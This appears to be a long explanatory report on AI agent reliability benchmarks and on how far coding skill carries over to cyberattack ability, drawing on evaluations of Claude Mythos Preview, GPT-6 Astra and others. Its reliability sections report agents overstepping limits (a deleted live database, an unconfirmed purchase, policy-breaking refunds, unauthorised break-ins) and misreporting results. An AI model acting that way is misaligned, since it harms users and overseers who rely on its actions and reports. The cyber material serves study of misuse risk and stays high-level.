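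This measure can be misleading because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. In the team's airline results, published as *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, while another with 78.5% accuracy has a consistency of only 0.50. For a user who wants the work done, pass^k is more informative because it counts only successes.

### How errors add up over a chain

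Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose it notices half of its errors and retries each of those steps once. The success rate per step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 97.4%, and the agent completes all 20 steps 59% of the time. The result is sensitive to how many errors the agent notices and how well the retries work:

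| What happens after an error | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent notices none | 36% |
| It notices half, and a retry works 20% of the time | 40% |
| It notices half, and a retry works 95% of the time | 59% |
| It notices all, and a retry works 95% of the time | 95% |

Real agents can do much better than the independent calculation suggests, partly because errors are concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half, its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of the tasks instead of 36%. The banking benchmark has this pattern. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, so if every task had the same chance of success, at most 0.4% of tasks would succeed four times in a row. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, more than 30 times as high.

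Many errors also do no lasting damage. An unnecessary search only wastes time, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. If an agent had to get all 250 steps of a task right and got each one right 95% of the time, it would finish about three tasks in a million. Claude Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, so most of its steps must have been far more reliable than in this example or possible to correct.

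Other dependencies make chains less reliable. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account early on may get every later step wrong. A retry can also repeat the original mistake. In one of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o mini tried to split the price of a flight between several gift cards and a credit card, but the amounts didn't add up. The booking tool rejected the request with the same error message each time, and the model resent it unchanged dozens of times until it reached the 200-step limit. Retrying also doesn't help when the first action can't be reversed. If the agent in Mei Davis's task exchanges the chair first, it can't return the bottle under the shop's policy.

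Agents recover well when a tool breaks. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and almost all agents in the airline results kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt some models more than these technical faults did. An agent can tell from a timeout that something is wrong, but a valid request with the wrong booking number may produce no error message. The share of errors an agent notices therefore depends partly on the software it uses.

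### What current agents get wrong

Bandi and colleagues used a model to assign each failed task in *MCP-Atlas* a main cause. Multiplying those shares by each agent's failure rate gives the percentage of all tasks lost to each cause. Two models with nearly the same score lost tasks in quite different ways:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Used no tool | 1.9% | 0.3% |
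| Chose the wrong tool | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrote faulty parameters | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Didn't recover from an error | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Misunderstood the task | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Stopped too early | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Other | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Across all 20 models in that study, 63.3% of failures had nothing to do with the tool calls, so better request formats would not fix them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each its company's newest model in the study, had almost stopped quitting early but more often misinterpreted the data they had collected.

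Agents make some wrong calls because they guess when they should ask. Scale AI's HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a suitable question. Scale AI's overview page lists the best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Shi and colleagues saw the same problem in the banking tasks, where some models settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted instead of checking it.

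Agents break policy less often than they used to. In the airline results from Rabanser and colleagues, the three highest-ranked agents broke a rule in 1% to 3% of tasks, while one of the weakest did so in a third. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. Agents sometimes break a rule even when they have the facts they need to follow it. GPT-4o mini looked up a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another run of the same task, it correctly refused.

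An agent can also report success when it has failed, or do the work correctly and then give the user false information. GPT-4o mini once correctly moved five bookings to a cheaper class, then told the customer this saved $14,965 when it saved $23,553. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. For the highest-ranked agent on the airline tasks, a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's statement that it has finished a task is therefore weak evidence that it has.

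Unwanted side effects can matter more than an unfinished task. Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Newer models may be better at staying within their instructions. In an OpenAI test with very hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what it was allowed to do in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This was one test, designed by the company that makes both models, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra never oversteps in other situations.

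### Faults in the tests

An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Some official answers required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Some tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible. Accuracy rose substantially when the team left out the faulty tasks. Sierra has since corrected many of them, but scores from before the corrections understate what those models could do.

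Other faults make scores too high. When the right response is to refuse, the correct final database is the original one, so an agent that does nothing passes. OpenRouter points out that an agent could turn away every customer and get credit for these tasks. The search for exact text can instead fail a good answer, such as a reported saving of "$23,552.50" when the program searches for "23553".

The simulated customer adds errors of its own. It may end the conversation before the agent has finished, or reveal its hidden instructions. Replacing the model that plays the customer changes every agent's score, so results from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. A real customer might correct a misunderstanding that a simulated one leaves uncorrected, or explain the request less clearly, so the size and direction of the overall bias are unknown.

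Changes in how a benchmark is run and graded can look like progress. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge for *MCP-Atlas*, allowed more tool calls and began retrying calls that had failed for temporary reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% under the original rules and 69.8% under the new ones. The pass mark is also lenient for some purposes, since an answer with three of four facts right passes even if the fourth is wrong.

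Contamination affects these benchmarks as well. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results because the examples in its scaffold included test tasks. OpenRouter expects leaked tasks to inflate scores less on these benchmarks than on question-and-answer tests, because the agent still has to carry out each step correctly.

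A check of the final state can't detect that the agent broke a rule along the way, as with the missing confirmation in Mei Davis's task. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each run to find such breaches. This covers much more of the agent's behaviour, but the breach rates then depend on another model's judgment, which can also be wrong.

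## Opposing views of what coding ability means for misuse

Agents now finish many programming tasks unaided and rarely send other software a badly formed request. People who accept this still disagree about whether it makes harm more likely. They mostly disagree about cyberattacks, because breaking into computers involves writing and running programs. Some developers and government bodies treat progress in coding as a warning and want precautions now. Their critics reply that a lack of code seldom holds attackers back and that AI companies exaggerate. Others expect the same skill to help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders get it first.

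### Five premises

The argument for concern builds up in steps. Each conclusion in the table needs the premise beside it and all the premises above it.

| Premise | Conclusion if it holds | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models complete useful programming with little help | Models can replace some skilled labour | Only people who can correct a model's work benefit |
| Attackers need the same kinds of work | Models can do part of an attacker's work | Coding ability is a poor guide to attack ability |
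| Skilled labour limits many attackers | Attackers with a model could attempt more attacks, or harder ones | Attackers save money but attack about as often as before |
| Safeguards and restricted access don't remove the gain | Attackers can get this help in practice | The gain is hypothetical while the controls last |
| Defenders don't fully offset the gain | Harm increases | Attempts may increase, but total harm doesn't |

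Most of these premises are matters of degree, so one can be partly wrong without undermining the rest. For example, "with little help" may be too strong, since OpenAI's researchers often have to step in on longer tasks. This weakens the argument about beginners, but a skilled attacker can step in just as the researchers do.

Besides writing code, attackers have to choose a target, get access to it and turn that access into money or information. Suppose programming takes up 20% of a group's working time. A model that did all of it instantly would let the group run at most 25% more operations. If programming took up 80%, the group could run up to five times as many. A group that already has enough programmers, or no reason to attack more often, would gain less in either case.

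The premise about skilled labour is probably weakest for states, which can recruit and train people. States matter a great deal, since the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames them for three quarters of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. But the premise is only about many attackers, so it can still hold for a three-person criminal gang even if it fails for a well-staffed intelligence agency.

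Safeguards do hinder users. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation RAND in which models refused at least once to answer half of the participants with AI access. Of those refused, 40% (one in five of all participants with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups.

An attacker can avoid such refusals by switching to an open-weight model, whose developer can't enforce safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of attack tasks that models can handle doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's coding horizons recently have, open-weight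 models four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a quarter to a half as long as the leading closed models could. Even perfect safeguards on closed models would then delay attackers' gains by only some months.

Whether harm increases also depends on the share of attempts that succeed. If attackers make three times as many attempts and defenders halve the success rate, successful attacks rise by 50%. If defenders cut the success rate to a third of its earlier level, the number of successful attacks stays the same, though organisations that are slow to repair known flaws may suffer a larger share of them.

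### Novices, experts and agents acting alone

A model can help a beginner do something new, help an expert work faster, or carry out an operation with little human direction. Each of these needs its own kind of test, but people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Kind of help | What a test has to measure | How it could increase harm |
|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | Beginners with the model against beginners without it | More people are able to attack |
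| Expert uplift | Skilled attackers with the model against skilled attackers without it | Existing groups attack more often or reach harder targets |
| Autonomous action | What the model achieves alone, given a goal, tools and access | The number of attacks depends on computing costs more than on staff |

The RAND trial mainly studied people with limited skills. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them using AI, tried to break into test systems. On the easiest complete exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises, with or without AI.

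Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If each of four groups had about 40 people and about 30% of each group finished, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 20 percentage points.

AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Such help could lead more people to attempt attacks, even if few of them finish one. The study covered attackers below expert level, and its participants used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It therefore doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 help beginners or how much any model helps professionals.

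Other tests measure what models can do autonomously. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. A beginner would have to arrange that access, so the result doesn't measure novice uplift. Still, a beginner would have much less to do with a model that needs only a goal and network access.

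The absence of autonomous attacks is equally weak evidence about experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated in February that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that this didn't remove the risk, because attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses, which allowed more attacks with less expertise. His remark combines expert uplift (more attacks by existing groups) with novice uplift (attacks by less skilled people), but either could happen without the other.

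### Coding progress as an early warning

People who want immediate precautions argue mainly that models are improving quickly. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio believes that models' usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block this use. If he is right, waiting for proof of serious harm would leave organisations too little time to repair their systems. The AI Security Institute expects future models to be more capable and concludes that "investment now in cyber defence is vital".

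People can hold this position without believing that AI has already made cyberattacks much worse. The *International AI Safety Report* found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

Some developers have acted on similar reasoning. Anthropic decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because attackers could use it to find and exploit unknown flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold in advance, treating a model as a critical risk if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes OpenAI's promise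 to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Events since April support the case for acting early. The AI Security Institute couldn't say then whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because the institute's simulated network had no active defenders. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a more secure simulated network in every completed run, though the institute hadn't planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the result shows what they can do but not what the public could get from them. An organisation that had waited for this result before improving its defences would have lost almost eight months.

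A warning is harder to act on if nobody has agreed what should trigger a response. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a training session. When Platformer asked whether these models met the critical threshold, OpenAI didn't reply. Restricting a model as a precaution also keeps it from security researchers who would use it well.

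### Security, motive and organisation

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender argue instead, in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), that the recent hacking incidents were failures of security. They say phrases such as "rogue model" make a product look powerful while shifting responsibility away from the company that built it. Bender had told the BBC in May that AI companies' warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

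Other commentators on the Hugging Face incident agree about the security failures. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames OpenAI's lack of protections and Hugging Face's vulnerable database. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server.

These failures help explain how the break-in could happen, but they don't show that it took little skill. OpenAI says its models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, so Hugging Face had no existing fix to install. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look capable, so the critics have reason to want independent evidence. The AI Security Institute's tests provide some, because the institute doesn't sell models.

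Weak security can also make an AI that only speeds up routine work more dangerous. Suppose a hundred companies have left a well-known flaw unrepaired and a gang has time to attack five of them. The work takes no advanced skill, but an AI agent that made it ten times as fast would let the gang attack fifty. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. NCSC treats poor security as a reason for more concern about AI, whereas Gebru and Bender use it to explain why the models' role looks exaggerated.

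Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study of agent reliability with Rabanser, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They add that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They distinguish inventing a technology from developing it into useful tools and from its spread through society. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they see most advances in generative AI so far as inventions, with widespread adoption still a distant goal.

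For attackers, this distinction means that a better model doesn't immediately lead to more crime. Someone has to turn it into a dependable tool, and gangs have to reorganise their work around it. But criminals may adopt such tools faster than law firms do, because they don't have to satisfy regulators or worry about professional liability. The *International AI Safety Report*'s evidence of active use suggests that adoption has begun, but not that it has transformed what attackers can do.

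The critics' point about motive has official support. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase those actors' speed, scale and efficiency. Someone who already intends harm may therefore cause more of it. In an earlier forecast, reported in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, NCSC likewise expected AI to improve existing attack methods rather than create new ones.

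### Giving defenders the skill first

Defenders could repair the same flaws that attackers could exploit. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Help Net Security, this programme, Project Glasswing, is meant to secure important software before comparable tools spread. Restricting the model is therefore both a precaution and a bet on defence, because it gives defenders a head start. The AI Security Institute also calls these abilities "dual use" and thinks they could bring "game-changing improvements in defence".

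Defenders have an advantage in that they can inspect all of their own code, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. But installation takes time. Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers have one as good, and need two months to find a flaw and write a fix. Users then have three months to install it. A company that updates its software every month would be protected, while a hospital that updates old equipment once a year might not be.

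A head start helps defenders less with flaws that are already known. RUSI reports that the NCSC expects attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. For these flaws, defenders have to install existing fixes or replace the equipment, and finding more flaws doesn't help. The agency's response to the December test results reflects this. It advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

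The period of restricted access can also be short. In June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders' advantage then depended partly on how well those safeguards worked.

### The facts in dispute

The opposing views differ on whether programming skill carries over to attack skill. If the two rise together, a jump in coding ability is a reason to take precautions before anyone has tested the model on attacks. Otherwise, only direct tests of attack ability can justify those precautions.

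Evidence of actual misuse can help decide between these views. If groups that adopt capable models start to attack more often or reach harder targets, a shortage of labour was probably holding them back. If they achieve about as much as before, Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case that other obstacles matter more.

The number of flaws that defenders find doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from models' coding ability, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Which side gains more could also differ between a large software company and a small business with old equipment.

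A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may have given it too little time or computing power. The AI Security Institute capped each run of Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens and expected that a higher limit would have improved the results. An attack that succeeds in a simulation might also fail against people who are actively defending a real network.

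## Whether programming skill carries over to cyberattack skill

Claude Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer by METR's measure in February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. It was also good at finding and fixing security flaws, but in Anthropic's tests it almost never managed to write an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two months later Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits routinely, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to. Programming skill therefore probably carries over to cyberattacks, but a model can be a very good programmer for some time before it becomes a capable attacker.

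### What attack work adds to programming

Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project and looking for a security flaw in it begin in much the same way. Someone reads the code, guesses where it might go wrong, runs it, and uses the result to guess again. Many security flaws are ordinary bugs that give an outsider some control. The agent loop and tools such as debuggers and command lines suit both jobs. Carlini and colleagues believe the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

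Attacking a live network involves difficulties that programmers mostly don't have. A programmer has the code and usually some tests, while an attacker sees only part of the system and may never learn whether an action worked. Defenders can also respond, for instance by cutting off access. Mistakes are harder to recover from too. A programmer can run a faulty program many times before showing it to anyone, but an attacker may get only one attempt, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

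Programming skill should therefore help attackers most with work they can rehearse on a private computer with the code at hand, and least with attacks on a network that people are monitoring. Public evaluations cover the first kind of work much better than the second.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, an agent tries to exploit a deliberately flawed system to find a short piece of hidden text, the flag. It submits the flag as proof, so a program can do the scoring. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the best models.

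The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own puzzles by difficulty. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025, but Mythos Preview has since solved them 73% of the time. However, each puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the agent knows from the start that a weakness exists. It also gets a clear sign when it succeeds, and nobody tries to stop it.

### Reproducing and exploiting known flaws

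*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 real software projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write an input that crashes that version but not the repaired one. This is close to the reverse of SWE-bench, in which the agent has to repair the fault.

CyberGym also has faults like those in SWE-bench. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). Most often, the repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so an input that did what the task asked could crash both versions and fail. Other inputs passed by triggering the wrong flaw. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%), but Ding and Wu judged that 89 of its passing inputs had triggered a different flaw and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient.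 Excluding these lowers its score to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgments, and Ding and Wu want independent checks. The stricter count isn't necessarily a better measure of misuse risk, because a flaw other than the one described may still be useful to an attacker.

An agent that passes *CyberGym* hasn't shown that it can find a flaw without a description, or that it can do more than crash a program. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also tests whether an agent can find and repair the flaw, in 920 tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into unauthorised control of the program. Cheng and colleagues ran each of its 898 tasks with a two-hour limit and the usual protections switched off. ExploitBench tests a similar skill on 41 flaws in a single widely used program, and awards credit for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control.

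These tests give very different impressions of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym*: known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's simulated company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| *ExploitGym*: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

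Models differ little where the work resembles debugging and greatly where the agent has to produce a complete exploit. All the models in ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly got much further. *ExploitGym* estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in its tasks can give an attacker control at all, so Mythos Preview's score there is better than it looks. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the possible tasks and Opus 4.6 on 2.6%.

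A modest improvement in skill can produce a tenfold increase in completed exploits. If an exploit has ten steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes 2.8% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 88% of the time finishes 28%. Models that steadily improve at general debugging could therefore complete almost no exploits for several generations and then a great many.

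### Simulated networks

AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether an agent can combine the separate skills. Each range has several computers with weaknesses arranged in a chain, and the agent has to get from one end to the other. AISI estimates that the 32-step company network in the table would take a human about 20 hours.

Scores rose quickly after the first test in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the whole company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It was also the first model to complete a second range, a simulated industrial site, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Since then, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed the harder network AISI described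 in December.

The first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended company systems.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April account describes how Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview look for unknown software flaws, partly because it had nearly reached the top of existing benchmarks and partly because a model may simply remember a flaw that is already public. They report that it found and exploited such flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

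Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret. Security professionals hired by the company reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The search also took many attempts. For one operating system, Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

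On a set of repaired flaws in a web browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic. Across this test and a variant without those two, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The 181 successes are therefore evidence more of reliability than of range, though one reliable exploit may be enough for an attacker.

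Carlini and colleagues write that the Anthropic model's cyberattack abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so this is the best direct testimony that general skill carries over. But they credit three improvements together, so their statement doesn't show what better programming alone would have done. Training that isn't aimed at exploits may also include closely related practice, such as finding and fixing flaws.

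### Epoch AI's review

After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, some critics suspected that its abilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

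This also explains why some critics saw no difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, or used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The practical gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, so AISLE's result is only partial evidence against a practical gain.

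Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case no tool could have shown much of an advantage.

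The closest thing to a hard benchmark for finding flaws is a private Anthropic test in which the model has to find a flaw and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview did so 76.7% of the time, Mythos 5 80%, and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%, which gives the Mythos models a real but moderate lead. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's abilities are not just hype. It thinks the main advantage in this work is that Mythos raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

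### Cyber scores beside coding scores

Cyber and software abilities have grown at similar rates. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability and with a low limit on tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. Leaving out any one model gave a cyber doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a cyber doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

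Time horizons on attack and software tasks differ more in length than in growth rate. Lyptus Research estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about three hours on attack tasks. That is a quarter of METR's estimate for software tasks and below the lower end of METR's confidence interval. Lyptus limited each task to two million tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

Mythos Preview seems to have improved more at cyberattacks than at programming. It was far above AISI's cyber trend, but adding it to METR's software results only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. But METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they may have hidden a similar leap in programming. AISI's tasks had also become too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest ones every time.

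The clearest attempt to separate the two skills came with Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview was announced. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes large gains in programming. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi reads the results as showing about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6.

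But the separation wasn't complete. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 recent flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of the hardest flaws. A model that programs better may gain some attack skill even when its developer tries to prevent it.

Specialising in code doesn't guarantee good judgment about security, though it seems to help. *TOSSS* (2026) measures how often models choose secure code over code with a known flaw. On C and C++, Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 0.680, below the average of 0.756 for all models tested but well above the 0.480 of Mistral's larger general model. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can write exploits, which is far harder than choosing the safer of two pieces of code.

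### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

Coding and cyber scores would rise together even if programming practice did nothing for attack skill. A new model is usually trained with more computing power, more data and more reinforcement learning in tool use than the last one. If these changes add ten points to both scores each generation, the scores correlate perfectly, but a developer who added only programming exercises might see no change in attack skill. Developers may also train models directly on security tasks, since they sell to companies that want their software checked.

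An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would give one copy of a model extra programming practice with no security content, and give a second copy an equal amount of practice in something else, such as mathematics. If only the first copy improved on attack tests, the programming practice would be the likely cause. If both improved equally, general reasoning or persistence would explain more. Opus 4.7 comes close to the reverse of this experiment, but measuring the effect of the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

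Forecasters have less need to know why programming and cyberattack skill improve together, because as long as developers keep improving all of a model's skills at once, a model that programs much better than the last one will probably be better at cyberattacks too. The cause matters a great deal to a developer who wants to sell a strong programming model without the attack skill.

### Experiments with people

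None of these benchmarks measures uplift, because they don't involve human participants. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study of human attackers, with 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them security experts. Each worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with both the search engine and a language model. Because everyone got the model second, practice or tiredness could explain a difference in results between the two hours.

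RAND's 157-person trial gave AI to only half of the participants. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. The comparison includes only people who finished, so it would understate the time saved if AI helped some slower people to finish at all.

These results from 2025 chatbots went out of date quickly. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Almost all the human participants had failed the harder challenges, though they had been given eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful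 security knowledge, and the researchers did little more than deal with processes that had stopped responding.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the agent can now do this. That is plausible, but researchers ran the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often a beginner would succeed. One model also saved time and money because of what another had already done to the same target. Opus 4.6 failed almost all of *ExploitGym*, so the challenges in this experiment must have required much less skill than writing a new exploit for well-tested software.

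Results for skilled people point to larger gains. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day competition. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams did worse with it. RAND's data suggested the opposite pattern. But the teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been better to begin with.

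The software around the model, called a scaffold, matters for cyberattack skill too. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents at finding flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. An agent using ARTEMIS, a scaffold built for this purpose, found nine real flaws and did better than nine of the ten professionals. Agents using general scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. In 2025, at least, a good coding agent needed further work to become a good security tester.

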